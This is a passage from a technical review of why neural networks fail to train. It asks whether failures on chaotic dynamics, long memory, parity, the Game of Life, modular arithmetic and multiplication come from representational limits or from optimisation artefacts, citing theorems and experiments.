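$$D_{t+1} = \min(x_t,\,1-x_t) \pm a\,D_t,$$

with a plus sign when $x_t$ is below ½. Starting from 0.3, its size is 92 after 10 steps and about 94,000 after 20. If the loss is the squared error at step 20, its gradient is twice the error times $D_{20}$. An exact fit therefore still has a gradient of zero, but the curvature there is $2D_{20}^2$, about 18 billion, and gradient descent is stable only at learning rates below about 10⁻¹⁰. The gradient is also useless a short distance away. At $a$ = 1.9999 it would predict an error of about 9, although every state lies between 0 and 1.

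Clipping does not solve this, because the most distant time steps still dominate the gradient's direction. Another option is to constrain the network so that its Jacobians cannot stretch any vector. In the tent map, this means keeping $a$ at 1 or below, which makes every trajectory settle at a fixed value. The gradients no longer explode, but the network can no longer represent chaos, which is a representational limit rather than an optimisation artefact. Mikhaeil and colleagues make this objection to several published designs that guarantee bounded gradients.

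Their own remedy, sparse teacher forcing, changes the training instead. Every $\tau$ steps, the program replaces the network's state with one inferred from the data, after computing the loss. This puts the network back on the true trajectory and cuts the product of Jacobians. They suggest an interval of

$$\tau = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda_{\max}},$$

the time an error takes to double. For the tent map, that is a single step. The network then only has to predict each value from the true previous one, and the average curvature of the loss falls to about 1/6. Learning rates up to about 12 are stable, with the same network and the same data.

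Mikhaeil and colleagues tested the method on simulated chaotic systems, a temperature record from Jena and recordings of brain activity. The intervals that worked best agreed well with the formula. On the Lorenz system, a simplified model of atmospheric convection, an LSTM reproduced the dynamics well with an interval of 30 steps but not with 5 or 200. Ordinary training with clipped gradients did much worse, even for LSTMs. Training on windows of the best length also did much worse when each window began from zero or from the network's own last state, so the correction to the state matters as well as the cut in the gradient.

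Sparse forcing leaves some growth between corrections, and Mikhaeil and colleagues do not present it as a full solution. Hess, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Teacher Forcing for Learning Chaotic Dynamics*, removed that growth by correcting the state partially at every step:

$$\tilde z_t = (1-\mu)\,z_t + \mu\,\bar z_t,$$

where $z_t$ is the network's state and $\bar z_t$ is the state inferred from the data. Each Jacobian in the product then gains a factor of $1-\mu$. If no Jacobian stretches any vector by more than $\sigma$, setting $\mu = 1 - 1/\sigma$ keeps the product bounded at any length. In the tent map $\sigma$ is 2, so $\mu$ is ½ and every factor has size exactly 1. The forcing stops after training, so the finished network can still be chaotic.

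The theorem therefore applies to networks that run freely over long sequences during training, and it does not rule out learning chaos by gradient descent. As a check, standard software can estimate the exponent from the data before training. If the estimate is positive, exploding gradients are to be expected over long free runs. If the data settle into a cycle, the task does not require exploding gradients, and the usual causes are more likely.

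### Long memory

A network can be perfectly stable and still become hard to train as its memory lengthens. Zucchet and Orvieto (2024), in *Recurrent neural networks*, explain this with a single linear unit, $h_{t+1} = r\,h_t + x_{t+1}$, where $r$ is between 0 and 1. An input fades by a factor of $r$ per step, so the unit remembers it for roughly $1/(1-r)$ steps, and no backpropagated derivative can explode. But the network applies $r$ at every step, and a longer memory retains the effects of more of those steps. A small change in $r$ therefore changes the state more. If the inputs are independent with variance 1,

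$$\mathbb{E}[h^2] = \frac{1}{1-r^2}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{dh}{dr}\right)^2\right] = \frac{1+r^2}{(1-r^2)^3}.$$

The square roots of these quantities give the typical sizes:

| $r$ | Memory in steps | State | Sensitivity to $r$ | Sensitivity after two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.3 | 16 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 7.1 | 501 | 0.70 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 22 | 15,800 | 0.71 |

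The sensitivity grows as the memory length to the power 1.5, much more slowly than the exponential growth of a true exploding gradient, but fast enough to make training difficult. If the task is to copy another such unit with $r$ = 0.99, and the loss is half the squared error, the curvature at the solution is about 250,000, so plain gradient descent needs a learning rate below 0.000008. Correlated inputs increase the sensitivity further.

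The last column includes two corrections that Zucchet and Orvieto analyse. The first multiplies the inputs by $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, which keeps the state the same size. The second trains $\nu$ instead of $r$, where $r = \exp(-\exp(\nu))$, so that equal steps in $\nu$ produce smaller steps in $r$ as $r$ approaches 1. The corrections remove the sensitivity without removing any solutions, because the unit can still reach every $r$ between 0 and 1 and an output weight can undo the input scaling. They work less well when inputs are correlated.

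For larger networks, the arrangement of the weights matters more. Zucchet and Orvieto trained linear networks with 64 hidden units to copy random linear networks with 10 hidden units. The fully connected networks struggled when the memory was long. They had more than enough units for an exact copy, so their failure was an optimisation artefact. A design with separate recurrent units and both corrections did far better with a tenth of the parameters. Most of the gain came from splitting the recurrent matrix into small independent blocks, which slightly reduced what the network could represent.

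Sharpness does not explain that gain, because in smaller versions the Hessians of the fully connected and separated networks had almost the same eigenvalues. But in the separated network, each very steep direction involved only a few weights, so Adam could take small steps in those weights and larger ones elsewhere. In the fully connected network, the steep directions were spread over many weights, so Adam had to take small steps in all of them.

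Long memory can also make the gradient vanish. Li, E and colleagues (2020), in *On the Curse of Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied linear networks in continuous time, where a target is a curve $\rho(t)$ giving the influence of an input after a delay $t$. In the simplified version they use to analyse training, the network approximates this curve by a sum of decaying exponentials, $\sum_i a_i e^{-w_i t}$. For each decay rate, the gradient of the loss $C$ is

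$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial w_i} = -2a_i\int_0^\infty t\,e^{-w_i t}\left(\sum_j a_j e^{-w_j t} - \rho(t)\right)dt.$$

The factor $e^{-w_i t}$ makes errors at long delays contribute almost nothing to the gradient. If the network has already fitted the short delays, the loss can therefore be large while the gradient is close to zero. Li and colleagues prove that when the missing part of the target lies at delay $D$, the time needed to leave this plateau grows at least as fast as $e^{cD}/D^2$ for some positive constant $c$. They saw similar plateaus in a tanh network trained with Adam on a nonlinear system, where the loss eventually fell further.

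The same long memory can also make the target hard to represent. If the influence of past inputs fades as $t^{-(1+\omega)}$, Li and colleagues show that a width of order $\omega\,\epsilon^{-1/\omega}$ is sufficient for an error $\epsilon$. Ignoring constants, for an error of 0.01 this width is 100 units at $\omega = 1$ but 25 million at $\omega = 1/4$. This is only an upper bound on the width needed, so it does not prove that smaller networks fail.

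Fitting a single exponential shows how a representational limit and a vanishing gradient can occur in the same run. Let the target be a bell-shaped bump of height 1 and standard deviation 1 at a delay of 50. Predicting zero everywhere gives a loss of 1.77. The best single exponential, with $w$ near 0.01, lowers this by only 2.6%, so about 97% of the loss is due to the representational limit. Training that starts from $a = 0$ and $w = 0.2$ also has a gradient norm of about 0.0002, so the loss curve is flat and it takes a long time to achieve even that 2.6%.

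### Functions that depend on every bit

The average sensitivity of a function on strings of $n$ bits is the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped alone, averaged over all strings. It is 1 for "what is the first bit?", roughly $\sqrt{n}$ for "are most of the bits ones?" and $n$, the largest possible value, for parity.

A one-layer transformer of fixed width cannot represent highly sensitive functions at every length. Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that the average sensitivity of any function such a model computes grows no faster than $\sqrt{n}$, up to logarithmic factors. Its attention layer reduces the string to a fixed number of ratios between weighted sums of its bits, and a fixed set of polynomial conditions on those sums cannot exceed this bound. No such model can therefore compute parity at every length.

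*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) gives explicit weights for a two-layer transformer that determines whether a bit string has an odd number of ones. The first attention layer averages the bits, which gives $k/n$ for a string with $k$ ones, where $n$ also counts one extra token. The next part of the network marks position $k$. In the second attention layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and another to even ones, and the difference between their outputs shows whether $k$ is odd. The network was correct on strings of up to 1,000 bits, but its margin is small. For even $n$, its final score is at most $2/n^2$ from zero, so at $n = 100$ it gives the right answer a probability of about 0.50005. Layer normalisation can make this margin as large as desired if its small stabilising constant is zero.

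Chiang and Cholak then trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads and the same position encodings, but none learned parity under any settings they tried. To see why their own solution was hard to find, they varied the one weight that produces $k/n$. The loss was optimal at the correct value of 1 and oscillated rapidly on either side. It oscillates because a weight of $1 + 1/k$ makes the network mark position $k+1$ instead of $k$ and give the opposite answer. That is a change of 2% for a string with 50 ones and 0.2% for a string with 500.

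This fragility extends beyond their construction. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) covers every transformer whose width is more than 12 times its depth. It gives a lower bound on the mean squared change in output after a random change of fixed length to the weights. If the outputs are 1 and −1, then however small the weight change, the output change on long enough inputs is at least about the average sensitivity divided by the input length $n$. For parity this bound is close to 1, which is the squared error of always answering 0. For majority and other functions whose average sensitivity grows more slowly than $n$, the bound falls to zero as $n$ grows.

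Attention spreads its weight over the whole string, so one bit usually has an influence of only about $1/n$. For each bit to be able to reverse the answer, layer normalisation has to magnify tiny differences, which also magnifies the effect of small changes to the model's parameters.

A solution can therefore exist even though training can't reach it in practice. Far from the solution, the gradient may contain almost no information about which parity is the right one, as the variance bound of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues implies, and its norm may be very small. Close to the solution, the loss can rise and fall so quickly that the gradient points the wrong way about half the time, and its norm may be very large.

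Training can still reach some sharp solutions. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on parity at fixed lengths from 4 to 30 bits and obtained successful runs, including 39 at 25 bits. They discarded the failures, so the success rate is unknown. In the successful runs, sharpness increased with length, and at 25 bits it jumped just as the loss fell to zero, so the jump was a sign of success. Their theorem concerns very long inputs, covers only transformers without causal masking, and describes the loss surface rather than the path training takes across it.

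### Hard to approximate, hard to learn

*The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, gradient descent cannot learn a target with a deep network if even very wide three-layer networks cannot do slightly better than always outputting zero. This holds even if the deep network can represent the target exactly.

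Their main example can be built from the tent map. Applying the map $n$ times gives a sawtooth, and checking whether the result is above ½ divides the interval from 0 to 1 into about $2^n$ alternating stripes. A deep network can compute the sawtooth with two ReLU units per application of the map. For $n = 30$ there are about a billion stripes, but a three-layer network with 1,000 units in each hidden layer produces at most about a million straight segments from a single input, so it cannot do much better than chance.

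The gradient at the start is tiny for both networks. Malach and colleagues use the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - y f(x))$, where $y$ is the correct answer of 1 or −1. While the outputs stay between −1 and 1, the gradient for each weight is, up to its sign, the average of $y\,u(x)$, where $u(x)$ is the derivative of the output with respect to that weight. Suppose $u$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of $x$. Neighbouring stripes have opposite answers and almost equal values of $u$, so they nearly cancel, leaving

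$$\big|\mathbb{E}[y\,u(x)]\big| \le \frac{L}{2^{n+1}}.$$

With 30 applications, this is less than a billionth of $L$. Such a small gradient hardly moves the weights, so the same argument applies at the next step. The general proof is similar. Wide three-layer networks can approximate any slowly varying $u$, so a target unrelated to all such networks is also almost unrelated to $u$.

The proof relies on substantial assumptions. The inputs are uniformly distributed and have a fixed number of dimensions. The gradient is exact, the initial weights make the output and its derivatives vary slowly, and the number of steps is at most polynomial in $n$. The comparison networks have more than polynomial width. Standard random initialisation meets the condition on the initial weights if the activation functions are smooth, but the proof does not yet cover ReLU. The proof also does not cover SGD, because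 specially built networks trained on one example at a time can carry out any efficient learning algorithm.

A second theorem covers statistical-query algorithms, which can use the data only through approximate averages. They can learn a family of functions slightly better than chance if and only if there is a fixed set of polynomially many features whose linear combinations approximate every function in the family slightly better than chance. No such set exists for the parities of all subsets of bits, although two-layer networks can represent each parity.

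Where this link holds, the gradient norm cannot distinguish a representational limit from an optimisation artefact. On the stripes, the three-layer network has the first problem and the deep network has the second, but both start with a loss near 1 and a full gradient near zero, and both stay there. A network can also have both problems. The three-layer network could fit a few stripes at the edge, but its tiny gradient makes even that improvement hard to find. Enlarging the gradient would not help much in practice, because rounding error and minibatch noise would be far larger than the signal.

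### Changing the route to the solution

Most of these tasks no longer produce bad gradients under a different parameterisation or training sequence. Teacher forcing solves the problem for chaos, and training $\nu$ instead of $r$ solves it for long memory. For parity, a model can write intermediate answers in a scratchpad. It computes the parity of the first $i$ bits from bit $i$ and the previous answer, so each step depends on only two bits. Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer this way and found that the solutions stayed flat even at around 300 bits.

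These successes are consistent with the theorems because each one changes a condition that the theorems assume. Malach and colleagues' result, for example, assumes that training starts from generic weights and uses only the final answers. A curriculum that first taught a deep network one application of the tent map, then two, would start each later stage from weights that already computed the earlier applications. But designing that curriculum would require knowing the intermediate steps, just as teacher forcing requires states that can be inferred from the data. When nobody knows the structure of the task, such help may not be available.

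Teacher forcing and a curriculum leave the architecture unchanged, so if the trained network then does the original task unaided, good weights existed and the first failure was an optimisation artefact. A scratchpad lets the model use more steps of computation on longer strings, so success with a scratchpad does not show that the same model could compute parity in a single pass. No curriculum can train a one-layer transformer of fixed width to do that at every length.

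## What evidence shows that a model cannot represent a task?

A single setting of the weights that does the task well shows that the model can represent it. Proving that the model cannot requires an argument that covers every possible setting. Failed training runs don't prove this, however many there are, because training tries only a tiny fraction of the settings.

Failed runs put an upper bound on how often the training procedure succeeds. If $N$ independent runs all fail, we can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about $3/N$, or 1% after 300 failures. But the rate may be that low even when some weights would solve the task.

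### Known weights that training rarely finds

Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that are alive or dead. At each step, a cell with three live neighbours becomes or stays alive, a cell with two keeps its state, and every other cell dies or stays dead. Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, worked out by hand 25 weights that let a small convolutional ReLU network predict the next step perfectly. They trained 64 networks of the same design from random weights, on a million examples each, and three succeeded. Predicting two steps ahead takes 48 weights, which they also worked out by hand, but none of the 64 networks trained on this task found a solution.

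In *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, Ahmed and Davis (2026) trained the one-step network 16 times with slightly different settings, and it failed every time. If the true success rate were 3 in 64, 16 straight failures would happen 46% of the time. When they replaced ReLU with SiLU, a smooth alternative, 15 of 16 runs succeeded. Because that change alters the function class, the hand-built weights, rather than the SiLU runs, show that the ReLU failures are optimisation artefacts.

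Changing the optimiser may not help either. *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* (2024) reports, without giving figures, that genetic algorithms and other gradient-free methods behave much like gradient descent on these minimal networks. Failure across several unrelated optimisers therefore doesn't prove that a model cannot represent the task, because we know weights that work for these networks.

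A proof by hand-built weights applies only to the exact network that contains them. In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) set the weights of a graph network so that it runs the Bellman–Ford shortest-path algorithm. To make this easier, they added a bias and a new route for edge lengths to the standard design, so their weights do not show that the unmodified network can run the algorithm in the same way.

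Failing to construct weights by hand is not evidence that a network cannot represent a task. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming for Prediction and Classification of Target Variables*, Garrido Merchán (2026) asked language models to write a network's weights from a small table of data, without training the network. One language model failed on a synthetic problem that another solved using the same network architecture.

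### What a lower-bound proof assumes

A proof of a representational limit applies only under its assumptions, usually about numerical precision, depth and input length. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) studies a single transformer layer that has to compose two functions, $f$ and $g$. The prompt contains a table of $n$ values for each function, followed by an input $x$, and the correct answer is $f(g(x))$.

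The layer has to distribute its attention over the table for $f$ before it has computed $g(x)$. It therefore cannot pick out the one entry it needs, and can only pass on a summary of the whole table. Each of its $H$ heads passes on a weighted sum of $d$ numbers and the total weight, with $p$ bits per number. The table itself contains $n\log_2 n$ bits, so the layer must make errors if

$$H(d+1)\,p < n\log_2 n.$$

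For example, a table of 1,000 values contains about 9,970 bits. A layer with 8 heads, $d = 64$ and 16-bit numbers can pass on only 8,320 bits, so it cannot always be right. But the theorem guarantees only that the error rate is at least about 5.5% in this case, so it would not explain why a trained model was wrong half the time. With 32-bit numbers, the layer can pass on 16,640 bits and the proof no longer applies.

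With unlimited precision, a layer can pack its whole input into a few numbers, and a large enough output network can then compute any function of them. *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (2024) proves that, even so, function composition requires either the dimension or the size of the output network to grow as a power of the input length. Even this stronger result therefore does not rule out function composition in a model with a large enough output network.

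Proofs for deeper models can require enormous inputs. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves that an $L$-layer decoder, the usual design for language models, cannot solve a composition task with $L$ sequential steps whenever

$$H\,d\,p \le n^{2^{-4L}}.$$

With 8 heads, a dimension of 512 and 16-bit numbers, the left side of the condition is 65,536. The condition then holds only if the input length $n$ is at least $10^{77}$ for one layer, or about $10^{1233}$ for two. The proof is the first of its kind that needs no unproven assumptions, but it cannot explain the failure of any real model because no real input is that long.

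Many other proofs concern a single set of weights that must work at every length. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) points out that for any fixed length we can construct a transformer that copies strings of that length, although trained transformers often fail on strings longer than those they trained on. A theorem about unlimited lengths therefore does not explain why a model trained on strings of 50 symbols cannot copy strings of that length.

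These theorems can still predict which trained models will generalise to longer inputs. C-RASP is a simple programming language based on counting. In *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025) prove that its programs compute exactly what transformers can compute when the transformers round to fixed precision everywhere except inside attention. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) trained transformers to recognise formal languages from strings of up to 200 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed high for languages that C-RASP can express and fell with length for the others, and this pattern held across random seeds. These falls are failures to generalise to longer inputs, so they would not explain a high training loss.

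### A network with an exactly known function class

The network in Kam and colleagues' main experiment is small enough to analyse completely. It encodes each number $a$ from 0 to 96 as the complex number $\omega^a$, where $\omega = e^{2\pi i/97}$. This is a point on a circle, and adding 1 to $a$ moves it 1/97 of a turn. For inputs $a$ and $b$, a network with $H$ hidden units outputs

$$\hat y(a,b) = \sum_{j=1}^{H} v_j\left(W_{1j}\,\omega^a + W_{2j}\,\omega^b\right)^k.$$

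The activation $z^k$ is holomorphic, meaning that it has a complex derivative everywhere. For the task $ma+nb$ modulo 97, the correct output is $\omega^{ma+nb}$. Expanding each power with the binomial theorem gives

$$\hat y(a,b) = \sum_{l=0}^{k} c_l\,\omega^{la+(k-l)b}.$$

The weights affect only the $k+1$ coefficients $c_l$, so every output is a combination of the same $k+1$ functions. A network with $k+1$ hidden units can already produce every such combination, so adding more units does not expand what it can compute. For $k = 3$, the four functions correspond to the tasks $3b$, $a+2b$, $2a+b$ and $3a$, so the network can compute $a+2b$ but not $a+b$. For the tasks in the experiment, good weights exist exactly when $m+n=k$.

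The same expansion gives the lowest possible loss. The loss is the average squared distance between the output and the correct point on the circle. Over all 9,409 input pairs, functions of this form with different exponents are uncorrelated. If $m+n \ne k$, the target is uncorrelated with all $k+1$ functions, which gives

$$L = 1 + \sum_{l=0}^{k}|c_l|^2 \ge 1.$$

The network's lowest possible loss is 1, which it reaches by always outputting zero. Kam and colleagues trained on a random 40% of the pairs, and a sample of that size typically lowers this minimum by only about 0.1%.

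Accuracy also has to stay at chance. Suppose the network's answer is whichever of the 97 points on the circle is nearest to its output. Adding 1 to both inputs multiplies each of the $k+1$ functions by $\omega^k$, so the network's answer moves by $k$ while the correct answer moves by $m+n$. If $m+n \ne k$, the difference between the two answers takes every value modulo 97 exactly once over 97 such shifts. So with any weights that give non-zero outputs, the network is right on exactly one input pair in 97.

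Kam and colleagues tested 35 tasks of the form $ma+nb$ and four nonlinear ones, such as $ab$, which the theory rules out at every $k$ they used. Five values of $k$ and three random seeds gave the 585 runs described earlier. All 510 runs on impossible cases failed, and 74 of the 75 runs on possible ones succeeded. The exception was one seed of $a+5b$ with $k=6$. The other two seeds solved it, so good weights were known to exist even before the longer rerun with gradient clipping.

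The 510 failures add little to the proof beyond a check that the program implements the network correctly. The 74 successes are more useful because they show that this training procedure nearly always finds good weights when they exist. All 585 runs used 128 hidden units, so only the proof supports the claim that width makes no difference.

This limit depends on details of the model that are easy to change. If each hidden unit had a bias, the expansion would also contain all the lower powers, and $m+n \le k$ would be enough. Kam and colleagues instead let the network learn its own encoding of the input numbers, and it then solved 38 of the 39 tasks for every $k$ and every seed.

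Only the task $ab$ still failed. With any encoding, the network's outputs for all pairs form a 97 × 97 table of rank at most $k+1$, while the table of targets for $ab$ has full rank and equal singular values. The loss for $ab$ therefore cannot fall below $1-(k+1)/97$, which is 0.93 for $k=6$. An ordinary ReLU network fitted the training data for all 39 tasks, including $ab$.

*Universal approximation with complex-valued deep narrow neural networks* (2023) proves that networks with holomorphic activations cannot approximate every continuous function, whatever their width or depth. This theorem alone would not have explained the 510 failures, because a network that cannot approximate some continuous functions can still fit 9,409 points exactly.

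### What a fixed loss floor looks like

For an impossible task of the form $ma+nb$, the holomorphic network's best loss should be about 1.00 for every width, seed and optimiser. A plot of the lowest loss against width would be a horizontal line at a height we could calculate before training.

Without the calculation, a loss that stays flat across widths is weaker evidence that a model cannot represent the task. Networks that fail to learn parity can also stall at the same loss across a range of widths, because they all make the same uninformative prediction, and the loss of that prediction depends on the task and not on the width.

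Kam and colleagues do not report gradient norms, but we can work out what these norms would add. The formula for the loss of an impossible task does not contain $m$ or $n$, so the gradient over the full set of pairs is the same for all these tasks, and following it only shrinks the output towards zero. If this full gradient were close to zero, that would suggest the run had settled. If it stayed clearly above zero, the loss could still fall, so the run would not have reached the floor.

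The gradient norm could not show that the task was impossible, however. On the solvable task $a+2b$ with $k=3$, a model with every weight at zero has an output of zero, a loss of 1 and a gradient of zero, exactly like a run that has settled on an impossible task.

### The bottleneck sweep

Kam and colleagues also looked for a limit in their ReLU networks for addition modulo 97 by varying the width of the narrow layer. The full sweep used three seeds for each width:

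| Units in the narrow layer | Training pairs | Unseen pairs | Median delay between fitting the two, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | chance | not solved | – |
| 4 or 8 | fitted | not solved within 50,000 steps | – |
| 16 | fitted | solved | 15,000 |
| 32 | fitted | solved | 7,250 |
| 64 | fitted | solved | 5,500 |
| 128 | fitted | solved | 5,250 |

Kam and colleagues interpret the sweep as a continuous path from a representational limit to delayed learning. The failures at one and two units resemble those of the holomorphic network, but no proof shows that a representational limit causes them here, and a single unit is enough to represent the task if the layers have biases. The sweep does show that widening the narrow layer makes the task easier to learn, but this could happen whether or not the smallest networks can represent it.

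The single-unit solution may be hard to keep as well as to find. In the version given earlier, the scores for neighbouring answers differ by as little as 1, while some scores are as large as 9,216. Kam and colleagues trained with strong weight decay, which would steadily shrink the large weights that produce those scores. Starting runs from the single-unit solution, with and without weight decay, would show how much weight decay affects whether training keeps it.

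### Changing the training to test for a limit

Researchers rarely have an exact description of the function class, so they usually change one part of the training or the model and see whether the failure goes away:

| Test | What success shows | What failure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Longer run, or a new seed, optimiser or learning rate | the original model has good weights | other procedures might find them |
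| Start at or near a known solution | random initial weights were the obstacle | the solution may be unstable, or the loss may favour other weights |
| Fit a tiny dataset | the model and training code work on those examples | a bug, poor optimisation or a severe limit |
| Wider or deeper model | the larger model has good weights | both sizes may be hard to train |
| Copy a teacher network of the same architecture | training can find that teacher's function | nothing about representation: the teacher's weights are a solution |

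If a model starts from a known solution, its initial loss shows that it can represent the task before any training takes place. How training then changes the weights depends on the loss function and on how stable the solution is. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) used recurrent networks whose weights gave exactly the right probabilities for small formal languages. When they trained these networks further with gradient descent, the weights moved away from the perfect solution and the networks got worse on test data. Penalties on the size of the weights did not prevent this.

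The frequencies in a finite training sample differ slightly from the true probabilities, so some imperfect weights have a lower training loss than the perfect ones. The optimiser therefore did not cause this failure. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, found the same problem in an LSTM, where the correct solution was not an optimum of the usual training objectives.

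A run can also stay at its starting point because it has no usable gradient. *Adaptive Neural Compilation* (2016) converted computer programs into network weights and tried to improve them by training. The gradients at the exact weights were too small for training to make progress, so the experiments started from a deliberately blurred version of those weights.

Small changes to a network's weights can ruin a working solution. Springer and Kenyon flipped the sign of one weight in a trained solution for the Game of Life and resumed training, and about 90% of these runs failed. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) used language models to write weights for networks that play small unpublished games. In 18 of these networks, the success rate fell from 51% to 4% by the first checkpoint of reinforcement learning. A random change of the same size cut it to 6%, so the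 solutions were fragile to random changes as well as to training.

Lehmann also let the language models design their own networks. One model's networks solved 89% of episodes on new levels with the weights it had written, but the same architectures solved 1% after training from standard random weights. Many had no gradient when training began. Without the written weights, researchers could easily have mistaken this failure for a limit on what the networks could represent.

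Fitting a tiny dataset is a good way to check for bugs, but it is poor evidence that a model can represent the full task. The holomorphic network with $k = 3$ has four free coefficients, so it can exactly fit any four pairs whose values of $a-b$ all differ, even when the task is $a+b$, which it cannot represent. Similarly, a linear model can fit any three of the four exclusive-or examples.

Training on the examples that the model got wrong is more informative. Lehmann's networks, which shared a fixed architecture with 57,289 weights, solved at most 11% of episodes on new levels. When the training data included those levels, they solved 90%. The architecture could represent good play on them, so the low score came from a failure to generalise. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar case. With the right weights, a language model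 could solve a set of logic problems perfectly, but in training it learned statistical shortcuts that failed when the mix of problems changed.

Success with a larger model does not show that the smaller one could not represent the task. Tripling the width of the one-step Game of Life network raised the success rate above 50%, although the original width was sufficient. A worse result from a larger model can be stronger evidence of an optimisation failure. The deep plain networks did worse than a shallower one even though they could have copied it.

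When the targets come from a teacher network with the same architecture as the student, a solution must exist, because the student could copy the teacher's weights. If the student fails, the failure is therefore an optimisation artefact. Success is less informative, since a random teacher may compute something much easier than the real task. For example, a holomorphic student with $k = 3$ might learn to copy every teacher with its architecture, but those teachers all compute combinations of the same four functions, and none of them computes $a+b$.

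### Comparing recurrent networks after heavy tuning

Collins and colleagues searched extensively for good training settings and compared the best results, because they had neither a proof nor hand-built weights for most of their recurrent networks. They studied six designs on six tasks, at up to four depths and at least six sizes. For each combination, an automatic tuner chose the training settings, ran the training to the end and used the result to choose the next settings. It adjusted between 10 and 27 settings, including the optimiser, learning rate, clipping threshold and initial weights. The study used thousands of years of processor time.

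To measure capacity, they trained the networks to memorise random binary labels. If a network gets a fraction $p$ of $b$ labels right, the amount of information it has stored, in bits, is

$$I = b\left(1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)\right).$$

A network that guesses binary labels is right with probability $p = ½$ and stores no information about them. One with 10,000 weights that memorises 50,000 binary labels perfectly stores five bits per weight. Measured values ranged from three to six bits per weight, with an average of about five, and most designs differed only slightly. Networks restricted to ReLU stored about 3.5 bits per weight.

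The designs differed much more on tasks that were hard to train. One task was to keep count of open brackets in ten streams of text at once, and another was to add numbers written as text. Plain networks with one layer eventually solved both, but they needed far more tuning than gated networks. With more layers, only the gated designs could still solve them. On the addition task, the plain network's best loss was still falling after more than 2,400 training runs, so a shorter search would have underestimated what the network could do.

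Ordinary users do far less tuning, so Collins and colleagues also tried 1,000 random combinations of settings on the bracket task. With one layer, training diverged for 21.5% of the plain networks and 12.0% of the LSTMs. With eight layers, the figures were 18.7% and 4.0%.

The finding that plain networks can store as much as gated ones is well supported, because it relies on successful runs. The claim that five bits per weight is a true ceiling is less certain. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot claim to have trained any of the models perfectly, and all the designs may have hit the same training limit before reaching the limit of what their weights could store.

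## What did the checks show in disputed failures?

In work on arithmetic, formal languages, graph data and differential equations, researchers have argued over whether a model cannot do a task or only failed to learn it. The strongest evidence in all four areas came from changing the training. Gradient norms were mostly useful for choosing what to change.

### Multiplying four-digit numbers

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer with four attention heads on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers, written with the ones digit first. After 13 epochs the network got about 81% of individual digits right but only about 1% of whole products, and it did no better after 60 epochs. A 12-layer network with eight heads did equally badly. Accuracy on the training examples was also about 1%, so this was not a failure to generalise.

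To see where learning stalled, they logged the loss and gradient norm separately for each digit of the answer, from $c_0$ (the ones) to $c_7$. The network soon learned $c_0$, $c_1$ and $c_7$, and the gradients for these digits fell to nearly zero along with their losses. It then learned $c_2$. The four digits from $c_3$ to $c_6$ kept producing gradients, but their losses levelled off.

The middle digits are harder because they combine more of the input. With input digits $a_i$ and $b_j$, long multiplication computes

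$$\hat c_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}, \qquad c_k = \hat c_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \lfloor \hat c_k/10 \rfloor,$$

where $r_k$ is the carry. The ones digit needs a single product of two digits, but $c_3$ depends on ten. The top digit depends on all 16, although the leading digits of the two numbers are often enough to guess it.

Bai and colleagues concluded that the network was stuck in a local optimum that lacked these long-range connections. The gradient norms do not establish this. With cross-entropy loss, the derivative for each possible digit's score is its predicted probability minus its target. If the network gives all ten digits the same probability, the vector of these derivatives has length $\sqrt{0.9^2 + 9\times 0.1^2} \approx 0.95$ on every example, even if no weights could do better. The norms for the middle digits therefore mostly duplicate the information in their losses.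 At a true local optimum, the remaining norms would have to come from minibatch noise or from digits whose gradients cancel.

The diagnosis depends instead on the same two-layer architecture reaching 100% accuracy when trained with a method called implicit chain-of-thought. At first, the training text includes the working, which for 12 × 34 contains the partial products 48 and 360 and the running total 408. After each epoch, the program deletes eight more symbols from the start of the working, until only the two numbers and the answer remain. The finished network multiplies without written working, just as the failed network had to. It got all 1,000 test products right after training on about 0.1% of the possible pairs, so it cannot have succeeded by memorising answers. Weights that solve the task therefore exist for this architecture, and the failure of ordinary training was an optimisation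 artefact.

The 12-layer failure is much weaker evidence by itself. But a wide enough 12-layer network, like the deep plain image networks, could probably contain a copy of the shallower solution, so its failure was probably an optimisation artefact too.

Bai and colleagues also tested their explanation by adding a second loss, which trained two attention heads in the second layer to encode the running sum $\hat c_k$ so that linear readouts could recover it. The readouts do not feed into the answer, so removing them after training leaves the network's predictions unchanged. With this loss, accuracy rose to 99%, which supports the idea that the failed network lacked the running sum. A comparison of the original two networks also supports it. The one trained with implicit chain-of-thought stored products of digit pairs in its first layer and retrieved them in its second. In the failed network,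 the predicted middle digits did not respond to all the input digits that determine their correct values.

But the extra loss gives the network an intermediate answer, so its success does not explain why ordinary training didn't learn that step. Other training recipes have also done better. Bai and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which a fine-tuned model with 2 billion weights reached 95%.

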